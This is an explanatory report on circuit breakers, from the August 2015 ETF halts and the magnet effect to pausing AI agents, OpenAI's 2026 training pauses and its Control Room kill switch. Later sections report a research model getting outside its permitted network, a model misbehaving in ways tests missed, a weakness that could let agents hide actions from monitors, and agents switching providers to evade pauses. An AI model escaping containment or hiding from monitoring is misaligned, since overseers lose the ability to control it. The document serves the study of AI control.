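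Many of the funds' holdings also opened late. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists most ETFs, open electronically at 9:30. At the NYSE, people can delay a stock's opening when buy and sell orders are far out of balance. The NYSE had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35 and 86% by 9:45. Other exchanges traded the unopened stocks in the meantime, but firms that priced funds had less reliable figures.

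The late openings also distorted the index that triggers the market-wide circuit breaker. The official S&P 500 index takes its prices from each stock's listing exchange, so it counted every unopened stock at Friday's closing price. The index fell at most 5.2%, while SPY's holdings fell 8% at actual trading prices. An index using current prices would probably have fallen past 7%, triggering a 15-minute halt in all trading. That halt would still have been in force at 9:40, when SPY had recovered to its opening price, so the outdated prices may have prevented an unnecessary halt.

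### Why the halts repeated

Limit up-limit down produced 39 halts on a typical day at that time, but 1,278 on 24 August. Of those, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Wilson and colleagues count 79 products on NYSE Arca that halted at least five times.

Part of the problem was that the price bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading as afterwards. A fund could fall 10% at the opening without halting, but then need several halts to climb back through 5% bands. One market maker (a firm that continually offers to buy and sell) described this to the NYSE as "elevator down" and "stairs up". Fifty halts occurred at 9:45, when the bands narrowed.

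The rules for reopening slowed the climb. NYSE Arca reopened a halted fund with an auction, which matches orders at a single price, and a "collar" limited how far that price could be from the last trade. The collar was 5% for securities priced up to $25, 2% for those up to $50 and 1% for those above $50, according to the Federal Register's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015).

Suppose panic selling pushes a fund to $80 while its holdings are worth $100. Buyers bid it up to the top of its 5% band, $84, and it halts for five minutes. The collar lets it reopen at $84.84 at most. If the next band centres on that price, trading can reach $89.08 before the second halt and $94.47 before the third. The price can return to $100 only after three halts and at least 15 minutes, whereas one halt followed by an auction at $100 would take five. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible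 for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that SEC staff reached a similar conclusion, that the narrow collars slowed the rebound and may have caused further delays.

Arbitrage should have closed such gaps, since buying a $100 basket for $80 is very profitable. Market makers told the NYSE that several safeguards had kept them from doing it:

- Halts in individual stocks and funds left them unable to trade one side of the position, or to price a fund that held the halted stocks.
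- Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices. A firm that bought at $96.00 and sold at $96.10 could lose the purchase but keep the sale. If the price had meanwhile risen to $103, its ten-cent profit would become a loss of $6.90 a share.
- Restrictions on short selling, which applied to more than 2,000 securities that day, made it harder to sell the basket.
- The index was close to 7% down, and firms feared that a market-wide halt would leave them stuck with their positions.
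- Brokers' risk limits under the Market Access Rule blocked some firms from adding orders until a person overrode the limit.
- Automated trading systems probably took the extreme prices for faulty data and shut themselves down.

Exchanges cancelled very few trades, and the market-wide halt was never triggered, so fear of these safeguards was enough to keep buyers away. The firms' shutdowns are the closest parallel to AI agents. Each firm's circuit breaker sensibly protected that firm, but when many tripped together, they removed the buyers who could have steadied the price.

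The NYSE had an interest in this account, because it draws attention away from the exchange's own late openings. Wilson and colleagues call the late openings at most a secondary cause. Some evidence for this comes from QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100. All its holdings opened on time at 9:30, yet it traded well below their value until 9:37.

### What the research couldn't settle

SEC staff stressed that 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. Their note described the morning in detail but didn't explain why some funds halted and very similar ones didn't.

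In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) examined how ETFs that halted differed from those that didn't. Of 1,569 ETFs, 302 had halted, and the paper compared the 926 funds with full data. Funds in the top quarter for growth in trading volume were 7 times as likely to halt as those in the bottom quarter. The ratio was 5 for loss of liquidity (orders available to trade against) and 21 for correlation with the S&P 500. Fund size made no consistent difference.

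Their statistical model also separated the 20 funds most similar to the S&P 500 into the seven that halted and the thirteen that didn't. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they fitted the model to data that included those funds, and the lowest-scoring fund that halted scored almost the same as the highest-scoring one that didn't. Across all 926 funds, the model explained only about a fifth of the variation.

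The SEC then hired the consulting firm Cornerstone Research to study linked markets. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 ETFs on which investors could also trade options, contracts to buy or sell at a set price. By Cornerstone's count, 90 of these funds halted, although an SEC cover memo mistakenly gives 90 as the number that didn't. Fifty funds halted more than four times, and one halted 11 times.

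Cornerstone compared the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, with its average over the next five days. In the first half hour, ETF spreads were seven times the average and option spreads were twice the average. SPY and a Vanguard fund, which both track the S&P 500, did not halt that morning, and their spreads were about six times the average. IVV, an iShares fund that tracks the same index, halted twice, and between the halts its spread exceeded 250 times the average.

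The halts may have driven traders away from IVV, or traders may have left first and caused the halts. In Gerig and Murphy's data, IVV had lost more liquidity than the other two funds in the opening minute, which makes it more likely that traders left before the first halt. Neither study can separate the two effects, and Cornerstone calls its work exploratory.

When an exchange halted an ETF, trading in its options stopped too. Options on halted funds also spent longer without firm prices, even after Cornerstone excluded the time of the halt. When IVV's options were open, however, their spreads were much like those of options on the other two funds. Cornerstone suggests that traders may price an option from a similar fund when its own fund is in trouble, and asks whether options should keep trading in that case.

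### Which rules changed

The trade association for fund companies argued that the halts themselves had worked. In ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*, it blamed the exchanges' uncoordinated reopenings: some exchanges returned waiting orders to brokers during a halt, while others held them. ICI had an interest in defending its members' products, but the later changes mostly dealt with openings and reopenings:

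| Problem on 24 August | Change |
|---|---|
| Collars too narrow for prices to recover | NYSE Arca widened them to 10%, 5% and 3%, depending on price |
| Too many unmatched orders at reopening | NYSE Arca extends the halt automatically |
| Unreliable reference prices at the opening | The plan uses the previous close if a security has no opening trade |
| Trading resumed before new price bands arrived | Exchanges wait for the bands |
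| Exchanges reopened in different ways | Exchanges standardised automated reopenings |
| Stop-loss orders added to the selling | The NYSE stopped accepting them |

NYSE Arca was first to act, widening the collars for its daily opening from 8 September 2015 (NYSE, 2015). It adopted the same percentages for reopenings after the SEC approved the change in January 2016 (*Order Approving Proposed Rule Change*, 2016). The joint changes took longer. *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (Compliance Week, 2016) reported that exchanges were still working to make their halts consistent nearly a year after the event, and NYSE Arca filed its part of the new reopening process in October 2016 (SEC, 2016). The fund company Global X attributes the standard reopenings and the new reference price to this work.

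Wilson and colleagues expected the new reference price alone to remove 80–90% of spurious halts. The plan now doubles most bands only at the end of the day.

### The magnet effect

A halt can also do harm before it starts, because investors may rush to trade ahead of it. Economists call this the magnet effect. If the index is down 6% and a 7% drop will stop trading for 15 minutes, an investor who might have to repay a loan during the halt has a reason to sell now, and her sale pushes the index closer to 7%. Agents might similarly rush to transact as they approach a transaction limit.

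*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors anticipate a halt, and compares it with the same market without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, volatility and trading rose sharply as the price neared the threshold, and large falls became more likely relative to large rises. An earlier version of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) concludes that a breaker makes the price more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it.

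According to the working-paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), circuit breakers can raise or lower investors' welfare. A halt does harm when it stops people from sharing risk, for example by selling shares to someone who can better afford a loss. It helps when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

The magnet effect is hard to measure in real markets because the news that moved a price close to its threshold may well push it the rest of the way. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) partly avoids this problem by studying stocks close to their own price ceilings during a market collapse. The ceilings' magnet effect grew as a market-wide halt became more likely, and by one measure it was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the halt threshold. The result comes from a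 small group of stocks.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. Individual investors dominate that market, so the finding may not apply where institutions do most of the trading.

The choice of trigger may reduce the effect. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, halts have smaller side effects when they depend on the price's volatility than when they depend on the price itself. An agent platform could similarly base its trigger on how fast transactions multiply, since agents would find it harder to tell how close that measure was to the limit. Agents also react faster than people, so any rush to finish before a halt could be over in seconds.

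### The case for halts

Halts have one clear benefit. Price bands stop a sell order from executing at an absurd price when there are briefly no buyers. In the crash of May 2010, before the bands existed, the prices of more than 300 securities varied by more than 60%, according to Financial Advisor. Wilson and colleagues list many faults in the halts of 24 August, but think the halts probably dampened volatility somewhat.

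The halts of March 2020 are better evidence for a market-wide breaker. The US market stopped four times that month as the pandemic spread, and a working group set up by the exchanges reported in 2021 that the halts appeared to have calmed trading without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own rule, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it. But the halts did avoid the main fault of 24 August, because they stopped the funds and their holdings together for the same 15 minutes.

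In an MIT Sloan article, Chen still questions whether the market needed so many halts "when it was going through a major fundamental shock". If prices were falling because companies were worth less, a halt could only delay the fall. But a delay has some value when brokers need time to collect money from customers or traders need time to read the news.

### What a false halt costs when agents are working

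A halt costs more when it interrupts agents in the middle of their tasks. Suppose a marketplace with 200,000 active agents stops everything for an hour by mistake while 5% of them are in the middle of a purchase. If each interrupted purchase costs $60 to sort out, the repairs cost 10,000 × $60 = $600,000. If another $400,000 of profit is lost for good because customers buy elsewhere, and 500 outside businesses lose $2,000 each while they can't use the marketplace, the total is $2 million.

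These figures are invented, but they show that a short halt can still be expensive. A five-minute halt would interrupt just as many agents mid-purchase, so the $600,000 would stay the same. The operator could avoid most of it by refusing new purchases and letting agents finish those they had started, though this would let a real cascade run a little longer.

The outside businesses are in a similar position to the firms that priced ETFs. A company whose agent sells holiday packages needs current prices for flights and hotels. If the marketplace halts the hotel agents and leaves the airline agents running, the package agent has to guess hotel prices or stop selling. If its owner has given it a fail-safe for strange prices, it will stop, and its customers' agents will send their requests to its competitors.

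False halts also lead people to remove the brake. In 2006, RIPE advised networks to stop using flap damping because it did more harm than good. An agent's owner can act even faster, by deleting a limit from the agent's software. If each false halt led 1% of owners to do this permanently, and this raised the cost of the next cascade by 1% of $50 million, the false halt would cost an additional $500,000.

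### How likely a cascade must be

An operator who receives an alarm has to decide without knowing whether it is real. Let p be the probability that a harmful cascade is under way. Let C be the cost of a false halt, and L the loss that a halt would avert in a real cascade, after subtracting the disruption it causes. A halt has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and waiting has an expected cost of pL. Halting is therefore better when

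p > C / (C + L).

With C = $2 million and L = $50 million, the threshold is 2/52, or about 3.8%, so the operator should halt even if the alarm is 95% likely to be false. Adding the $500,000 for owners who remove their limits raises the threshold to 4.8%. If a milder brake, such as a temporary slowdown, costs $200,000 when unnecessary and averts the same loss, its threshold is 0.4%.

With one cascade a year, only about 1% of alarms from the hourly monitor in the discussion of triggers were real, which is too low to justify a halt but high enough to justify slowing agents down. Over a year, halting at all 88 false alarms would cost $176 million to avert a $50 million loss, while slowing agents down each time would cost $17.6 million. If the operator waited for a second, independent monitor to agree, 53% of the confirmed alarms would be real, which would easily justify a halt.

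A slowdown will probably avert less than a halt does. The table assumes that it averts half the loss, and gives the expected cost of each choice in millions of dollars:

| Chance of a real cascade | Do nothing | Slow down | Halt | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.99 | Do nothing |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.96 | Slow down |
| 5% | 2.50 | 1.44 | 1.90 | Slow down |
| 10% | 5.00 | 2.68 | 1.80 | Halt |

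At 5%, a halt is better than doing nothing, but a slowdown is better still. The slowdown is worth using from about 0.8%. Having it available raises the threshold for a halt from 3.8% to about 6.7%, because the halt must now avert enough additional loss to justify its extra cost. The main argument for graduated measures is that the operator can respond to weak evidence with a slowdown and keep the halt for strong evidence.

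Limit up-limit down already uses a mild first step, a 15-second limit state that comes before any halt and usually makes one unnecessary. After 24 August, Wilson and colleagues suggested studying whether the limit state should last longer. A mild first step may also weaken the magnet effect, since agents have less reason to rush to act before a slowdown than before a complete stop.

The rule is only as reliable as the estimates of C and L, and nobody has measured either for agents. The threshold for a halt would be 7.4% if L were $25 million and 0.2% if L were $1 billion. An operator who assumes a large enough loss can therefore justify halting at almost any alarm. L also shrinks while the operator waits, because a halt can't avert losses that have already happened.

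A slowdown that is too weak can fail to stop a cascade. Suppose each mistaken order leads to three more, and the operator blocks half of all orders. Each mistake still leads to 1.5 others on average, so the cascade keeps growing, only more slowly. The operator should therefore decide in advance how long to wait for mistaken orders to fall before turning the slowdown into a halt.

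## What does one platform's pause stop, and what keeps running?

A pause, like a slowdown or a halt, affects only the activity that the company imposing it controls. Most agents depend on several companies, so when one company pauses its part, some of the work continues elsewhere. OpenAI paused parts of its AI work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, but those pauses covered research and internal use, not the agents its customers run.

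### Five points at which to stop an agent

Suppose a furniture retailer has a stock-keeping agent that runs on provider A's model. By one o'clock the agent has done four things:

- ordered 500 chairs from a wholesaler, whose own agent runs on provider B's model
- scheduled 40 emails to customers for two o'clock
- written a script that cuts the price of unsold sofas by 1% every hour
- started a sub-agent on the retailer's server, using an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run)

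If provider A stops all output at one o'clock, the retailer's agent can't make further decisions. But the wholesaler still packs the chairs, the emails still go out at two, and the sub-agent keeps working, because none of them needs provider A. If nobody notices the script for a day, it lowers the price of the sofas by 21%.

Someone could also withdraw the agent's tools, credentials, network connection or means of payment:

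| Point of stopping | Who can act | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | The provider or the agent's owner | New decisions by agents that use the model | Queued emails, scripts, sub-agents on other models |
| Tool access | The tool's operator or a gateway | New calls to that tool | Jobs that the tool has already accepted; calls to other tools |
| Credentials | The service that issued them | New logins | Open sessions, if the service checks only at login |
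| Network | Whoever runs the agent's machine | Messages in and out | Work on the machine itself; jobs held by outside services |
| Payment | The wallet, card issuer or card network | New payments | Completed payments, orders on credit, free actions |

Disconnecting the retailer's server would isolate the sub-agent, and the script too if it runs on that server. The emails would still go out if an outside mail service holds them, and the wholesaler would still have its order.

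A company can build or buy a "kill switch" that acts on several of these points with one command, but it works only on systems the company has connected to it. The retailer's switch could cancel the emails, revoke the agent's credentials and shut down the sub-agent if somebody had registered it. It couldn't stop the wholesaler's agent, or an agent that an employee runs from a personal account.

The order of the steps matters too. An agent that has lost its model can't cancel the 500 chairs. The retailer could instead block payments and new orders, let the agent cancel what it can, and then cut off the model. That makes sense if the agent just ordered too many chairs, but not if an attacker controls it, because the attacker would have more time to act. If the retailer cuts off the model first, a person would have to cancel the orders, which is possible only if the records list everything the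 agent started.

Stopping an agent also doesn't correct what it has already told others. If it gave 20 suppliers' agents the wrong delivery address, and each passed the address to five hauliers, 100 hauliers now have it.

### Agents that switch to another provider

Software like that tested in *ContinuityBench* may treat a provider's pause as an ordinary outage and within seconds switch to another provider, where the agent's activity continues.

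Suppose each mistaken message leads to R more, and agents contact one another at random. A provider that serves a share f of all agents pauses them, but a share s of those switch to a rival and keep running. The pause stops a share f(1 − s) of all agents, which reduces R to R × (1 − f(1 − s)). If the provider serves 40% of agents and half of them switch, the pause stops 20% of all agents. An R of 1.2 falls to 0.96, so the cascade dies out. An R of 2 falls only to 1.6, so the cascade keeps growing. Even if no agents switched, R would be 1.2 and the cascade would still grow. Stopping it would require pausing more than half of all agents.

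One provider's pause can therefore end a weak cascade but probably not a strong one. The estimate understates what one company's pause can do when a cascade stays mostly within one marketplace or one customer's team of agents, because the company running that marketplace or team can stop nearly all the participants. It overstates the effect when many of the agents run on open-weight models, which no provider can pause. The agents' owners can still stop them, and other companies can refuse their calls and payments.

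### What OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI's pauses followed the Hugging Face attack in July and a second containment failure in September. They applied to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and inference, which means running a model to produce output.

| What OpenAI stopped | How long it lasted | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| From July: frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Workloads resumed one at a time | Runs without those abilities |
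| Disclosed on 18 August: RL training of the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Other research and work on customer products |
| The largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| September: certain training, evaluation and inference with tools, for the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Work on less capable models |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the details of the July and August pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*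 quotes the company's statement that it had resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, following the September pause.

OpenAI reopened in stages, without announcing a date in advance. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code in July, then checked each workload separately and required changes to some. In August, many workloads involving Astra, a model still in development, had to wait until staff moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research. Training restarted in October without internet access, after OpenAI used its own agents to test the new barriers and fixed the weaknesses they found.

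Traders know that a halted stock will normally reopen after five minutes. OpenAI instead set conditions for restarting and judged for itself when it had met them. Outsiders could check only part of that judgment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

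The pauses show that a company can choose to stop valuable work for days or weeks. OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards brought great cost and delay to its frontier research. But pausing training has no effect on a cascade among customers' agents, because those agents run on models the company has already released. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, distinguishes research settings from customers' use. One difference is that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

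Ecosystem damping would require pausing customers' agents, and those pauses would have to be far shorter than 11 days. At the $400,000 an hour in lost profit assumed for the marketplace in the discussion of false halts, an 11-day pause would cost about $106 million, not counting interrupted purchases or losses to other businesses.

### Stopping one customer's task

OpenAI can stop individual customers' agents, and it first tried a version of this control on its own staff. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. It restored limited access after adding, among other things, a monitor that follows each whole session. The monitor can stop the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

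OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The test is weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of failure, because OpenAI designed them using what it had learned from the earlier failures.

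For customers using Astra, similar software checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the software may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. When a developer's own program calls the model through the API, the task stops, presumably because nobody may be there to answer. OpenAI warns that the checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

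Asking the user works well when the agent is about to damage something that belongs to the user, but less well when it harms other people, because the user may want it to carry on. If an agent keeps making a supplier hold goods that the agent will probably never buy, the user loses nothing by approving. A task that stops in the API may also restart, because the customer's software can treat the stop as a fault and resubmit the task. Each attempt could leave another booking half finished.

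A monitor that checks one session at a time would also miss many crowd effects. If 10,000 agents each place one sensible order for the same sneakers, no single session looks wrong. Stopping the crowd would require a broader control, such as withdrawing the whole model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI already has systems that can take down models in its customer-facing service. But if 200,000 agents use a model and 500 of them are in a cascade, withdrawing it also interrupts the other 199,500, which were doing no harm.

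### How Control Room works

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a more precise tool for its own research, Control Room. Raj and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describe these steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests a unique identifier from Control Room. If the job uses a model as an agent, it must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough.
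2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a researcher or a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, Control Room marks it as terminated, and the engine refuses its further requests.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because requests pass through a few uniform routes there, while researchers write job code in many different ways and change it often. A job therefore can't avoid the stop by ignoring it. Switching to another OpenAI model within the research system doesn't avoid it either, because the identifier applies across all the models and engines the job uses.

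OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay comes from a cache, which presumably lets an engine reuse a recent approval instead of asking again for every request. Like the stale spending limit in the server purchase, the approval can be out of date, but for seconds instead of days. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds can make seven more in 35 seconds, and 1,200 such agents can make 8,400. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

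Control Room stops only model output. The research process may keep running, so a script that an agent wrote earlier could continue, as the retailer's price script did.

### The time before the order

Detecting a problem and deciding to stop a job can take much longer than the 35-second delay that follows the decision. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring first detected worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had up to 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and they were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. If both steps took the full time, the agent could make 720 tool calls before anyone ordered a stop.

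Under the 30-minute rule, the job stops unless someone can rule out the danger. An operator who must first prove that a cascade is real may wait too long. The rule suits research because most of the harm from a false alarm falls on OpenAI. If the rule were applied to customers, much of that harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

The process was slower in September, when a monitor detected that a research model had got outside its permitted network. A human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as OpenAI had expected it to. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and that someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. At the same pace, the model could have made 1,800 tool calls in that time. Control Room removes the technical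 part of this delay, but staff could still disagree about whether to act.

Automatic orders could also remove the human delay. In early September, stops still went through people, and OpenAI described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as a goal, according to The Next Web (2026). The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that by November the monitors could order Control Room to stop a job without human approval. This lets the monitors halt a job rather than pause it, and its value depends on how often they are right. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how many jobs Control Room has stopped or how many alarms were false.

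A monitor also needs access to the activity. METR and Redwood reported a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. A provider that extended it to every customer's agent would have to absorb that cost or raise prices.

### When the brake itself fails

Control Room is "fail-closed", meaning the engines refuse all requests if the service goes down. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to frontier research in November and was due to cover the remaining research within days. The rule prevents an attacker from disabling the brake by crashing it, but it also turns every outage into a false halt. A service with 99.9% availability is down for nearly nine hours a year.

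Losing nine hours is a nuisance for research, but if a provider applied the same rule to customers, a hospital's booking agents would stop along with everyone else's. The provider could let the engines rely on the last approval for ten minutes during an outage, which would keep agents running through short failures. But if the outage came just before the order to stop a harmful job, that job could continue for up to ten minutes.

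A protective stop inside the infrastructure can cause problems elsewhere. On its status page, OpenAI describes an incident in which a circuit breaker had paused certain scheduling operations. The automated systems that allocate computing capacity to models then interacted badly, and API requests slowed or failed for about 30 minutes. Google's June 2025 outage began in another kind of control, a system meant to enforce quotas.

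OpenAI's design would also be harder to apply to customers' agents because a customer can resubmit a stopped task as a new one in seconds. A research job needs an approved safety case, so its owner can't easily restart it under a new identifier. For customers' agents, the provider would have to attach the stop to the customer's account, and even that wouldn't help if the customer moved to another provider.

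### Starting again

Before restarting the furniture retailer's agent, somebody has to find out what happened during the pause. The chairs may have arrived, customers may have replied to the emails, and the sofas are now cheaper than the price in the agent's notes. If the agent resumes from where it stopped, it will act on information from one o'clock. It should first reread its orders, prices and spending limits, and its owner should delete any queued jobs that no longer make sense. Some payment mandates will probably have expired, and the agent will need new ones.

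A platform that paused many agents also has to control how quickly they return. If 10,000 agents come back at once with 30 waiting tasks each, the surge of 300,000 tasks could overload the services they call or trigger another pause. Readmitting 1,000 agents an hour would take ten hours, but the operator could check for rising errors after each group. If the first group caused problems, the operator would have to stop at most 1,000 agents again.

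## Why might platforms damp too little, and can they coordinate?

A platform that stops a runaway agent loses fees and annoys customers, while much of the benefit goes to other companies. Economists call such a benefit a public good because it helps everybody, whether or not they helped provide it. Companies tend to provide too little of a public good unless they can share the cost or have their own reasons to provide it.

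### Five platforms and a shared benefit

Suppose five equal platforms can each run a damping mechanism that costs $4 and prevents $10 of harm, with the benefit shared equally among them. A platform that damps alone would pay $4 and gain $2, so no platform damps alone. If all five damp, each pays $4 and gains $10, which leaves it $6 better off.

The platforms may still not all damp, because each is better off by 2 if it leaves the damping to others. When the other four damp, the fifth gets 8 if it does not damp and 10 − 4 = 6 if it does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would.

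A large platform will damp even if no others do, provided its share of the benefit exceeds the cost. In this example, damping costs 4 and produces a total benefit of 10, so the platform needs a share of more than 40%. A platform that captures 60% gains 6, and the four smaller platforms share the remaining 4 without damping.

An agreement among some of the platforms could also work. If three of the five equal platforms agree to damp, each gives up 4 and gains 6. None has much reason to leave, because the other two would then only break even and might stop damping too. An agreement among all five is less stable, because a platform that left would raise its net gain from 6 to 8, and the other four would still profit from damping.

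### When the activity moves

The model so far assumes that agents stay where they are. Some will move to a platform that hasn't slowed them down, as they can with software that switches between model providers. Suppose that half the harmful activity on a damping platform moves to platforms that don't damp, and that the damping platform loses 3 of business to them. Each mechanism then prevents only 5 of harm, or 1 for each platform. If all five platforms damp, agents have no undamped platform to move to, and the original figures apply.

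| Platforms that damp | Each damper's net gain, no migration | Each non-damper's net gain, no migration | Each damper's net gain, with migration | Each non-damper's net gain, with migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 2 | −6 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | −5 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | −3 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | n/a | 6 | n/a |

With migration, the agreement among three platforms fails because each member loses 4. The platform with 60% of the benefit also stops damping, because it now gains 3 from damping at a cost of 7. An agreement benefits its members only if all five platforms join, and that agreement is unstable because a platform that leaves raises its net gain from 6 to 16. The other four then go from gaining 6 each to losing 3 each.

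How well this describes AI agents depends on how easily they can move. Switching to another model provider may take seconds. Leaving a marketplace is harder, because the agent has to find the same sellers elsewhere, register again and perhaps build a new reputation. Migration is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to damping for model providers than for large marketplaces or card networks. It is a smaller obstacle when rivals lack the spare capacity to take in the agents that leave.

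### Reasons to damp alone

Platforms already damp a good deal without an agreement. Rate limits protect a provider's own servers, and spending caps protect its customers from bills they might refuse to pay. If a mechanism costs a platform 4 but saves it 3 in other costs and brings it 2 of the shared benefit, the platform gains 1 overall and will damp whatever its rivals do.

The model therefore predicts that platforms will provide damping that protects themselves and neglect damping that protects third parties. Provider rate limits fit this pattern, since they are based on the load on the provider's servers and don't account for what agents do to other companies. But effects on other companies are much harder to measure, so the pattern doesn't prove that weak incentives are the cause.

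Reputation may also make platforms care about outsiders. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argues that AI companies have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. This argument is most convincing when the customer is the one harmed. It is weaker when the harm falls on others, since a customer whose agent gets her a cheap flight may never learn that it also held forty seats it didn't need.

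Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a gentler pressure he calls the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit, which would mislead rivals about its importance. A marketplace with good halts could attract sellers in a similar way if sellers can tell good halts from bad ones.

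Liability can make a platform pay for harm to strangers, but only if the victims can trace the harm to it. Suppose runaway agents on a platform would do $1 million of damage to other companies, and the platform expects a one-in-five chance of having to pay for it. Its expected bill is $200,000, so it has no financial reason to spend $300,000 on prevention, even though prevention would cost less than the damage. Tracing is easiest when one company's agents attack one victim, as in the Hugging Face incident. It is much harder when thousands of agents on several platforms each place one order too many. Amodei and thezvi both want to keep liability but think it can't ensure safety alone.

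### Halting one venue or all of them

Stock exchanges faced the same migration problem on 6 May 2010. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a stock whose price was moving sharply, but other exchanges kept trading the same stock at full speed. Sellers who didn't want to wait could send their orders to those exchanges, where there might be few buyers. The SEC later approved a common plan, limit up-limit down, that fixed this by making one exchange's halt apply everywhere.

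A halt on one exchange can increase the selling pressure on others. Suppose buyers want 100,000 shares of a stock, 60,000 of them on the main exchange, and sellers have 30,000 to sell. With every exchange open, the sellers use up 30% of the demand. If the main exchange halts and all the sellers go elsewhere, they use up 75% of the remaining demand for 40,000 shares. Even if half of them wait, the rest use up 37.5%. The halt eases the pressure on the other exchanges only if more than 60% of the sellers wait, which is the main exchange's share of the demand.

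If platforms set their triggers separately, a halt on one could also cause halts on others. Suppose five marketplaces each handle 100 transactions a second and halt at 120. If a false alarm halts one and its agents spread evenly over the other four, those four rise to 125 and halt too. If only half the agents move, the other four reach 112.5 and stay open.

Migration also means an operator must be surer that a cascade is real before it halts. In the earlier example, a false halt at one marketplace cost C = $2 million, and the probability of a real cascade had to exceed C / (C + L), where L is the loss averted. Suppose five such marketplaces could avert $50 million by halting together. A false halt would cost them $10 million in total, so the threshold is 10 / 60, or about 17%. A marketplace that halts alone would avert $10 million if none of its agents moved, and its threshold would be the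 same. But if half the activity moves, it averts only $5 million and the threshold rises to 2 / 7, or about 29%. A common halt is therefore worthwhile on weaker evidence than a lone halt that agents can evade by moving.

The historical evidence for common halts is thin. On 6 May 2010, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in its main S&P 500 future for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. The contract traded only there, so one exchange could halt all trading in it. But traders could still sell the shares in the index and funds that track it, and one recovery doesn't show that the halt caused it. The halts of 24 August 2015 stopped trading in some funds while many of those funds' holdings kept trading. The halts of March 2020 stopped the whole stock market and seem to have caused less trouble. These cases suggest that a halt should cover everything traders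 can substitute for the halted product, but none of them compares the same event with and without a common halt.

For AI agents, the substitutes are harder to list. An agent that can't book on one travel site can use another, call the hotel's own agent, or send an email.

### Promises to slow AI development

Platforms deal with one another for years, so each can promise to damp as long as the others do. In the model without migration, a platform that stops damping raises its gain from 6 to 8 for a month. If the others then stop too, it gains nothing in later months. Such a promise works only if the others can see who has stopped damping.

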